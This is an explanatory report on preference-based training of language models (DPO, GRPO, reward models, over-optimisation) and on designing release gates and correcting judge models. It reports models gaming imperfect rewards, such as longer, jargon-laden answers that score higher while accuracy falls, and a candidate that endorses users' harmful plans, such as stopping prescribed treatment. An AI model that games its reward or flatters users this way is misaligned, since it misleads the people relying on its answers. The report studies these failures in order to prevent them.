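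A less accurate reward model can therefore improve the trained model faster at first. If it ranks the answers correctly on nine prompts out of ten, with a score gap of 1 each time, a single step raises the average probability of the better answer to about 60%. With further training, however, it keeps raising the probability of the worse answer on the tenth prompt. The accurate but slower reward model would eventually produce the better model if the developer could keep training for long enough.

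Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example, and developers commonly adjust reward models to a similar overall scale. But that adjustment doesn't help if the scores are bunched together only for the outputs the language model writes. Suppose a reward model gives A 1.00, B 0.99 and gibberish −1. A weak language model that writes each a third of the time has a reward variance of 0.88, and it quickly learns to stop writing gibberish. A stronger one that writes only A and B, equally often, has a variance of 0.000025, and it learns almost nothing. The same reward model can suit one language model and not another, which may partly explain why mismatched reward models did so badly in Malik and colleagues' tests.

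For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a minimum time for raising the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 10,000 makes it about 22 times longer. The real slowdown can be greater, as in the two-answer example. Their proof that an inaccurate reward model can beat an accurate one uses a simplified model like the one above, with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. In experiments with real language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

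High variance is not enough, because random scores also vary a great deal and a model learns nothing from them. Before a long training run, a developer should sample outputs from the model it is about to train, have experts compare a few hundred pairs, and check both how often the reward model's scores match the experts' choices and how far apart those scores are. If the scores barely differ on most prompts, the developer can look for prompts where they differ more, as Meta did for AI Studio, or collect expert comparisons of the kinds of answers that the reward model can't yet tell apart.

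## Is it better to train on fixed preference pairs or on rewards for fresh outputs?

A developer can use a set of expert comparisons for offline training, in which the language model learns directly from the stored pairs, or for online training, in which a reward model built from the pairs scores new outputs. With the same comparisons, online training usually produces a better model but costs more to run. With either method, too much training eventually makes the model worse, though fresh expert judgments during training can delay that point.

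### Training on stored pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on stored pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, training tries to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(c) / π_ref(c)] − β log[π(r) / π_ref(r)] )

Here c is the answer the expert chose and r is the one they rejected. π(c) is the probability that the model in training would write c in reply to the prompt, and π_ref(c) is the same probability for a reference model, usually a copy saved before training. The first logarithm is positive if training has made c more likely, and the second is positive if it has made r more likely. The function σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between the two terms into a probability.

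Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The formula then gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning, and the loss falls to 0.22. The constant β determines how much the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must change to reach that 80%. The ratio changed by a factor of four here, but with a β of 0.1 it would have to change by a factor of about a million. Such a large change is possible because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small changes in each multiply into a large one.

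Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, explain where the loss comes from. Suppose the developer wants the highest average reward R, minus β times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The ideal model writes each answer y with probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is normally impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But rearranging the formula gives

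R(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

and Z cancels when the developer subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. In theory, then, DPO aims for the same model that reinforcement learning would produce.

### Training on fresh outputs

Reinforcement learning searches for that model by trial and error. In GRPO, the method Meta used for its AI Studio characters, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or programmed check scores them. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training makes the answer that scored 6 more likely and the answers that scored 1 and 2 less likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers, so the training data change along with the model.

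The drift penalty for each answer y is β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. The average of this logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one model differs from another. It is zero if the models are identical.

This is more expensive than DPO because the developer has to generate and score text throughout training.

### What stored pairs leave out

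Suppose a model can give a short correct answer, a short wrong answer, or a long, rambling one, and experts have compared only the two short kinds.

| Kind of answer | Before training | Possible result 1 | Possible result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 45% | 80% | 30% |
| Short and wrong | 45% | 8% | 3% |
| Long and rambling | 10% | 12% | 67% |

The DPO loss is the same for both results, because in each the correct answer is ten times as likely as the wrong one. The stored pairs contain no information about rambling answers, so the loss doesn't stop the model from writing them two-thirds of the time. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of this coverage problem, in which people label answers of a certain length and the model then shifts to longer ones during training.

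Reinforcement learning would sample the rambling answers as soon as the model began to write them, and the reward model would score them. But if the reward model was trained on the same pairs, its training data contained no rambling answers either, and it may score them too highly. Training would then make the model ramble more. Fresh outputs therefore reveal the new behaviour, but judging it correctly may require new expert labels.

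A programmed check that works on any output does not have this weakness. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes training a model whose outputs had to follow a fixed format. Under DPO with a weak drift penalty, the model began to break the format. Under GRPO, all of its outputs followed the format even with no drift penalty, because every malformed output earned a reward of −1.

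Matrenok and colleagues attribute part of DPO's problem to its use of comparisons. Training can widen the gap in probability between two answers while making both less likely, which shifts probability to answers outside the data. Their method, QRPO, instead gives each stored answer a target probability based on its own score. On a programming test, the average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 30.2% with DPO and to 32.7% with QRPO. QRPO's advantage over DPO is small, and the method needs a score for every answer, which expert comparisons alone don't supply.

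### A controlled comparison

The DPO loss also works on fresh outputs. The model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and the model trains on that pair. Researchers can therefore change where the answers come from without changing the loss.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training in 2024, using a close relative of the DPO loss. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. Both methods started from the same labels and the same 770-million-parameter language model. Online training reached a higher peak performance on all four datasets, with the largest gains on summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, since the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for the online method.

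The result is puzzling because both methods relied on the same pairs. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the answers from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on chat data |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the final online model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
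| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare this ability with the quality of what they write | They were worse at it, but it did not predict the quality of their writing |
| The loss causes trouble by pushing rejected answers down | Train only on the winning answers | The gap remained, except on chat data |
| The models are too small | Train models of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

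The first explanation fit the results better when the researchers trained only on winning answers. In that variant, offline training on the shuffled answers from an online run roughly matched online training. Variety may therefore matter more for some loss functions than for others.

Using answers close to what the starting model would write reliably helped offline training. Pairs that included at least one answer from that model worked much better than pairs from more advanced versions, even though the advanced versions wrote better answers. A developer may therefore gain less from DPO by buying expert comparisons of a stronger company's outputs than by buying comparisons of its own model's outputs.

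Online training also tolerated some staleness. Shuffling the online data slightly made no difference to performance, and only heavier shuffling reduced it.

### Is judging easier than writing?

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and reinforcement learning produce the same model under ideal conditions. The paper offers another explanation for the gap between them in practice, which is that judging an output is often easier than writing one.

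For example, the rule for a good summary might be that it mentions the main point and invents nothing. A reward model could learn that rule from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning could then train a model to write summaries that satisfy it. DPO has to learn how to write such summaries directly from the pairs, which takes more data because there are many more ways to write than there are simple rules for judging.

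The paper's experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with human-written ones. The model won 49.7% of comparisons after one pass of DPO and 52.2% after two. Online DPO from the same starting point reached 56.1%, or 59.3% when run after ordinary DPO, with no new human labels. In a separate test, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which supports the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

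If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. The paper tested this in two ways. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries by how closely their wording matched a hidden human-written one, which made judging as hard as writing because both required knowing the hidden text. Online training lowered this score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352.

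The results of both tests fit the hypothesis, but neither test rules out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them, and that alone could explain why the gap almost closed. In the hidden-text test, the reward model probably gave poor scores, which would make online training useless under almost any theory.

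The paper predicts that online training will have a larger advantage on long reports and multi-step tasks, where an expert can recognise good work much faster than produce it. The paper does not test such tasks.

Training on fresh outputs does not always work better than training on fixed preference pairs. Singhal and colleagues trained models on four artificial tasks, such as using as many different nouns as possible in a short text. On that task, a model trained with ordinary DPO on 50,000 preference pairs used an average of 12 nouns. Applying the DPO loss to fresh outputs, scored by a reward model trained on the same pairs, raised the average to 33.2. But PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also trains on fresh outputs, did worse than ordinary DPO on two of the four tasks, even with the same reward model.

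### How fresh do the outputs need to be?

Fully online training has to alternate between generating answers and updating the model, which can leave expensive computers idle. In semi-online training, a copy of the model writes answers for several training steps before the developer updates that copy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the copy while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta. The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved and the results of two chat tests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which GPT-4o judged.

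| Training | Maths (Math500) | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO, updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly behind on all three tests. In maths, a program checked and labelled the answers for every method, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the gap. The offline answers all came from the starting model and became less useful as training changed the model.

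Semi-online training gave most of the benefit of fully online training. On maths tasks, updating the copy of the model that generates outputs every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. On chat tasks, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable, and updating every 10 steps gave a lower ArenaHard score than fully online training. A developer would have to find the right interval for each task.

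The reward model also tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the answers grew longer during online chat training. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which saved version to test. Models judged the chat results, so the study can't establish how much of the improvement experts would recognise.

Fresh outputs also don't help with skills that the reward leaves out. Training only on chat prompts reduced the model's maths score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and maths prompts, with a reward model for chat and a programmed check for maths, gave a maths score of 57.3% and an AlpacaEval score of 65.6.

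Developers in other fields have made similar compromises to save computing time. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins, partly because the team can generate and evaluate candidates in large batches. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents entirely offline. The starting model makes several attempts at each task, a judge model scores them, and DPO trains on about 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts. Using the starting model's own attempts fits what Tang and colleagues found. If each attempt involves many searches and a long report, offline training may be the better use of a limited budget, even if the resulting model is somewhat worse.

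### When a higher score stops helping

Both kinds of training can go too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges and optimising language models against less accurate copies of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their finding that true quality at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levels off or falls while the copy's score keeps rising.

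For best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one of several answers, the curve has the form

true gain = a × d − b × d²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, and it is back to zero when the divergence reaches 16. The curve for reinforcement learning follows a different formula but also rises and then falls. Version 12 of Meta's AI Studio model may have been past the peak.

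DPO also over-optimises, even though it uses no separate reward model. Tang and colleagues found the rise and fall in both their online and offline runs, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO can over-optimise before it finishes its first pass through the stored pairs.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can safely push, given the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain is roughly

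gain ≈ s × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where s is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further drift brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of about 3.7 standard deviations and a million support about 5.3. A thousand times as much data improves the result by only 41%.

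The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The mathematics assumes that someone chooses every pair before seeing any results, so it doesn't show how much a developer could gain by choosing new pairs as the model changes.

A drift limit may also fail to prevent harm if the reward is bad from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions.

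| Training step | KL divergence | Reward in training | Accuracy on 84 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The reward rose while accuracy fell by a third. With only 84 questions these figures are rough, but a test of 320 questions before and after the full run leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers grew 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Only a limit below 0.0073 on this measure would have prevented the early fall, and it would have stopped training almost immediately. Regular checks of accuracy on test questions would have been much more useful.

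Testing the reward model before training with it is not enough either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring did better on fixed tests, but training with them usually produced worse language models than training with reward models that score immediately.

### Fresh expert labels during training

In its five-hour cycle, Cursor keeps collecting new reactions as its coding model changes. A developer can do the same with expert judgments. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how many labels this could save. Their offline baseline already trained a 9-billion-parameter model on fresh outputs, but its reward model had learned only from comparisons of the starting model's answers. Their online method collected new comparisons after every batch of 64 prompts and updated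 both models.

The best version also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small predictors estimated which answer in each possible pair would win. The method requested a label for the pair the predictors disagreed on most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched what the offline baseline achieved with 200,000.

This tenfold reduction in labels is the combined effect of fresh labels and the choice of pairs. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro rather than from people, who can get tired or misunderstand instructions. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. They extrapolated this from a fitted curve, and a billion is 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

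*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares ways of retraining models in rounds. Training the reward model on old and new comparisons together worked much better than training it only on the newest batch. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the safest choice, because models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method tested.

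Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written criticism as well as scores. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed alignment research project. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, and a copy of the model being trained served as the proxy, a cheap judge that scored most of the outputs.

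In one version of the method, the expert model graded some outputs and explained its grades. The researchers used these explanations to write a rubric for the proxy, then trained against the proxy's scores. Every 50 steps, the expert graded about 100 new outputs. If the expert's average grade had fallen significantly, the researchers paused training, collected fresh feedback, rewrote the rubric and resumed. They wanted to stop early because over-optimisation was hard to reverse.

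In the other version, they trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's written feedback and scores, and updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps. The percentages below are shares of the improvement from training on the expert's score for every output, which took around 100,000 gradings.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
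| Proxy trained on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Updating the rubric helped with stories but not with research plans, where the unchanged proxy did at least as well. Training the proxy worked much better on both tasks. The written feedback was important, because training the proxy only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of each update.

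These savings would still leave people with a lot of work. The smallest version of the story experiment began with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 per round. If a person needed ten minutes to read a story and explain a grade, the first batch alone would take 500 hours.

The expert was also a single language model, so the experiment avoided the disagreements that arise on a human panel. The same model gave the feedback and scored the results, which means "100%" refers to satisfying that model, not to writing stories that people enjoy. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. They also found no benefit from asking the expert about the outputs on which the proxy was least certain, in contrast to Asghari and colleagues' approach. However, they put only a few examples into the proxy's prompt for this test, which left little room for better-chosen examples to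 help.

### Starting from imperfect experts

Stored expert preferences can also be a starting point that later evidence corrects. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, develops this idea for problems where a system repeatedly chooses an action and observes a reward. The method, warmPref-PS, starts with a range of guesses about how good each action is. It uses stored preferences to make some guesses more likely than others, giving more weight to raters it estimates to be competent. It then draws one guess at random, takes the action that would be best if that guess were right, and updates the range based on the reward.

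Early on, the experts' preferences keep the system from trying many poor actions. As rewards accumulate, they can outweigh the experts' mistakes. In Agnihotri's experiments, combining the two reduced the total reward lost during learning, and online learning mattered most when the best behaviour was far from the starting behaviour. Agnihotri also tested the method with flawed experts and with wrong estimates of their competence.

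The mathematical results for warmPref-PS cover a much simpler setting than a chatbot, and they assume that the live reward fairly measures what the developer wants. If the experts are doctors and the live reward is a thumbs-up, the same method could gradually replace good medical judgment with whatever patients like to hear.

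## How can the sources be combined in one release decision?

It is safer for a developer to test a candidate on each source of evidence in sequence, and require it to pass every test, than to combine the results into a weighted score. In a weighted score, a large rise in thumbs-ups could outweigh a few dangerous medical answers. Running the cheap tests first reduces the money spent on bad candidates, and testing with live users last means that few people use a bad model.

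Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, some of whom ask about medicine or law, and the developer wants to replace its model with one that gives warmer, more detailed answers. The table shows one possible release gate. The costs are illustrative and assume that experts and testers are paid $100 an hour.

| Stage | Question | Cost | Delay | Users exposed | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
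| Automatic checks | Does it break anything that code can test? | Computing time | Hours | None | Repair and restart |
| Judge-model screen | Is it clearly worse on any broad type of request? | Computing time for 20,000 pairs | One day | None | Read a sample of the losses, then repair or drop |
| Expert comparisons | Is it worse, or more dangerous, where errors are costly? | 780 short comparisons, $6,500 | One week | None | Block |
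| Hands-on testing | Is anything wrong that nobody has measured? | Ten people for two days, $16,000 | Two days | None | Hold, and turn the complaint into a test |
| A/B test | Does it cause problems in ordinary use? | Staff time | One week | 100,000 | Return them to the current model |
| Monitoring | Has a rare or slow problem appeared? | Staff time, indefinitely | None | Up to 10 million | Roll back |

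Everything before the A/B test costs about $22,500 plus computing, and takes around ten days. Cursor, which can update its coding model every five hours, could not wait ten days before each update. A developer that updates this often could run the automatic checks and the judge screen on every version, and put one version a week through the whole gate.

A small A/B test greatly limits the harm a bad model can do. Giving the candidate to 1% of 10 million users for a week amounts to 700,000 user-days, while giving it to everyone for four days would amount to 40 million, about 57 times as many. But a small test can miss rare harms. If none of the 100,000 people in the test suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (the 95% upper limit), or 300 people among 10 million, so monitoring has to continue after the release.

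Requiring a pass at every stage also stops some good models. If each of the five tests before full release wrongly fails 5% of good candidates, independently of the others, about 23% of good candidates will fail at least one. After most failures, somebody should therefore read the candidate's outputs before the developer abandons it.

### One candidate with conflicting results

The hypothetical candidate passes every automatic check. The judge model ranks it above the current model on 58% of the 20,000 prompts, and on 56% of the 5,000 about medicine or law.

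Experts favor the candidate less, preferring it on 50% of 780 medical and legal prompts, with an interval from 46.5% to 53.5%. The candidate therefore passes a non-inferiority gate with a five-point margin. However, the experts also rate nine of its answers as dangerous, compared with two of the current model's. If both models were equally likely to give dangerous answers, a split this uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so these counts alone don't prove that the candidate is worse. The content of the nine answers is more informative, because in six of them the candidate goes along with a user's plan to stop a prescribed treatment.

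Ten testers then use the candidate for two days. Eight like it, but two complain that it agrees with everything they say. Under this gate, any two testers can put a release on hold without proving that they are right. The team then has three days to turn the complaint into a test, and someone who is not responsible for the launch date decides what to do with the result. This process prevents a vague dislike from holding up the release indefinitely.

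The team writes 500 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan. The candidate endorses the plan 12% of the time and the current model 5%, a difference of 7 points with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The developer blocks the candidate, even though the judge model and most of the testers preferred it and ordinary users might also have liked it.

Testers probably find more if they bring their own tasks. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. They also had language models rewrite coding problems for imaginary users and judge the answers from those users' point of view. When the prompts were rewritten for a beginner, the win rate in a comparison between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B went from 3% to 77%. Rewriting them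 without a particular user in mind moved it only to 6%. The size of the change means little because the study used simulated users and single-answer coding tasks. Still, ten testers working through one shared list would probably miss differences that their own work would reveal.

The developer reduces the weight on thumbs-up clicks in training, then puts the retrained model through the whole gate again, because the change may have made something else worse. The new version endorses 5% of bad plans, and experts again find it no worse than the current model. In the A/B test it gets 2% fewer thumbs-ups than the current model, but users send 4% fewer corrections and return just as often.

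The developer should now follow the rules it wrote before the test. In this gate, a rise in corrections or a fall in return visits can block a release, while a fall in thumbs-ups only prompts a closer look. The developer therefore releases the new model. If the update had been meant only to please users more, the same results would be a good reason to keep the old model.

The developer releases the new version to 10% of users, then half, then 95%. The remaining 5% keep the old model for a month, which lets the developer separate the effects of the update from those of a holiday or a news event. The developer also rehearses rolling back to the old model, which took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o.

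Monitoring measures can also reward the wrong behavior. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that until September 2026, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena based its "steerability" score for AI agents only on whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to score if it made more mistakes, and earned nothing if it got everything right. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. The hypothetical developer would have made the same error if it had counted successful corrections instead of all corrections.

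### Correcting a judge model with a few expert labels

On medical and legal prompts, the judge model gave the candidate a win rate of 56% and the experts gave it 50%. The developer can combine the two with a method called prediction-powered inference. It estimates the win rate from the judge's many verdicts, then subtracts the judge's average error on the prompts that experts also labelled. In the form given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

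J_all − (J_lab − E_lab)

where J_all is the judge's win rate on the large set, J_lab is its win rate on the labelled prompts, and E_lab is the experts' win rate on those same prompts. If the judge preferred the candidate on 57% of the labelled prompts, the corrected win rate is 56 − (57 − 50) = 49%.

This correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever caused it, as long as the labelled prompts are a random sample of the large set. If the developer had sent experts only the prompts it was worried about, the correction would be wrong for the others.

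But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. A weighted version lets the developer rely less on a poor judge:

E_lab + w × (J_all − J_lab)

This is the same as the formula above when w is 1, and the judge has no effect when w is 0. If w is 0.32, the candidate's win rate is 50 + 0.32 × (56 − 57) = 49.7%.

To see how many expert labels the method saves, suppose the two models are evenly matched, the judge has no overall lean, and judge verdicts are so cheap that their number is effectively unlimited. Let a be the share of prompts on which judge and experts agree, and m the number of expert labels. The variance of the estimate is then

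- 0.25 / m with experts alone
- (1 − a) / m with the unweighted correction
- 0.25 × [1 − (2a − 1)²] / m with the best weight, which is 2a − 1

The unweighted figure is 1 − a because the judge's error on a prompt is 0 when it agrees with the experts and plus or minus 1 when it doesn't. The table shows how many labels each version needs to match the precision of 780 labels from experts alone.

| Judge agrees with experts | Best weight | Labels needed, unweighted | Labels needed, weighted | Saving with the weight |
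|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 1,060 | 700 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 780 | 585 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 470 | 400 | 49% |

At 66% agreement, the unweighted version adds so much of the judge's random error that the developer would need 36% more expert labels than if it ignored the judge. At 75% agreement, the developer would need the same number with or without the judge.

Real AI judges are often close to the first row of this table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons, which would save about 13% of labels if outcomes were balanced. GDPval's automated grader agreed on 65.7%. A 10% saving on 780 comparisons is about 80 comparisons. That is worth about $670 for short answers, which might not justify the extra work, but about $14,500 for tasks that take an expert 109 minutes to judge.

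A more accurate judge would reduce the number of expert labels needed. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased correction can reduce that number by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing its most capable model usually has no stronger judge available.

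The correction is also necessary when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In one demonstration, GPT-4 graded exam answers from Claude Sonnet and from hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes corrected. The corrected versions scored lower because GPT-4 shared some of Claude's mistakes and marked the corrected answers wrong.

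The developer also can't estimate the judge's errors once and reuse that estimate for the next candidate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge marked biology answers from two models. On a scale from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one, the judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying one shared correction to both models' biology results led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The developer therefore has to pay for new expert labels for each candidate.

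*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a related method for a release gate with a fixed threshold. The developer uses a small labelled set to estimate how often the judge wrongly passes and how often it wrongly fails an answer, then uses those rates in a test that limits how often an unacceptable model passes the gate.

### How a gate wears out

All these calculations assume that the developer tests one candidate. In practice, a training run produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the developer picks the best.

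Suppose 20 checkpoints are each exactly as good as the current model, and the developer compares each one with the current model 500 times. The standard error of each win rate is 0.5/√500, or 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent results will be about 1.87 standard errors above the average, so the top-scoring checkpoint will win about 54% of its comparisons by chance. Each checkpoint has only a 2.5% chance of passing a superiority gate by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 40%.

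The developer can avoid this problem by using the first 500 prompts only to choose a checkpoint, then running one more test that compares it with the current model on a fresh confirmation set of prompts. The gate applies to the second result. A checkpoint that is only as good as the current model will average 50% on the new prompts and have a 2.5% chance of passing.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is still worthwhile if some checkpoints really are better. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the top scorer will have a measured win rate of about 54.6% and a true win rate of about 50.8%, so most of its apparent lead is luck.

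A confirmation set also becomes less useful with reuse. If the candidate fails and the developer adjusts it and tries again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection. Even with new prompts every time, ten attempts with models that are no better than the current one give a 22% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore replace the prompts after each use, limit the number of attempts and record every failure. The hypothetical team followed part of this rule when it checked its repaired model on 500 new prompts about bad plans, because the old ones had guided the repair.

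### Twenty-seven variants in a public arena

The best-known dispute about this problem concerns Chatbot Arena. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 of its head-to-head contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A company could see the scores of all its variants and release only the best.

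Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means one copy would beat the other 52.4% of the time. The two confidence intervals overlapped, but four other models still ranked between the copies. In a simulation, testing more variants raised the best score, though they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

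Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated that the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

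Arena seems to be right about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. That is far below 100 points, but similar to the gap between two identical copies that had four other models ranked between them. With 1,000 votes per variant, the inflation would be about 25 points.

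Fresh votes remove the luck but not the other advantages of private testing, because a company that tries 27 variants also learns what voters like. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have been clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to optimise for human preference. Arena then added the version of Llama 4 Maverick from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Willison also objects to Arena's early defence that it published only the score of the model a company released. That policy lets a company pick its best result while the others stay hidden.

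Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under an earlier policy, Arena, then called LMArena, put a special mark on a model's score if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This covers more models, but Arena no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough. If the old votes stay in the score, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points.

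Companies must also confirm in writing that a model given early public access on the site is identical to the one they will release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026). Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. It also keeps a public list of the models it retires, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. But it has not adopted their two main proposals, which were to publish every private result and strictly limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a company test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles.

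No outside critic counts the variants a developer tests internally, so the developer should keep a list of them and show it to whoever approves the release.

### Why a training reward should not be the only gate

A fresh confirmation set corrects for lucky scores but not for a consistent bias in the measure. A reward model that overrates long answers will also overrate them on new prompts, so a model that has learned to write longer answers will still score well. Training also selects for such errors much more strongly than choosing among 20 checkpoints does, because it adjusts the model over thousands of steps towards whatever the reward overrates.

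OpenAI's GPT-4o update had this weakness, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were both a reward in training and a measure in A/B tests. Any rise in thumbs-ups would have been partly a result of training the model to get them. Return visits and side-by-side choices were less directly tied to the reward, but they would also favour a model that people enjoyed.

Training on material that resembles a test can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain with real voters. Even so, a developer could double a test score this way without making the model much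 better at other tasks.

A release decision can still use a training reward as a reason to reject a candidate. If the score falls after training that was meant to raise it, something has probably gone wrong. But a high score should not be enough for approval. Meta tried to use one score for both training and release decisions by setting an upper limit on reward-model win rates, but its own best versions exceeded the limit. Cursor separates the two uses more, training on users' reactions but testing each new version on its own benchmark before release.

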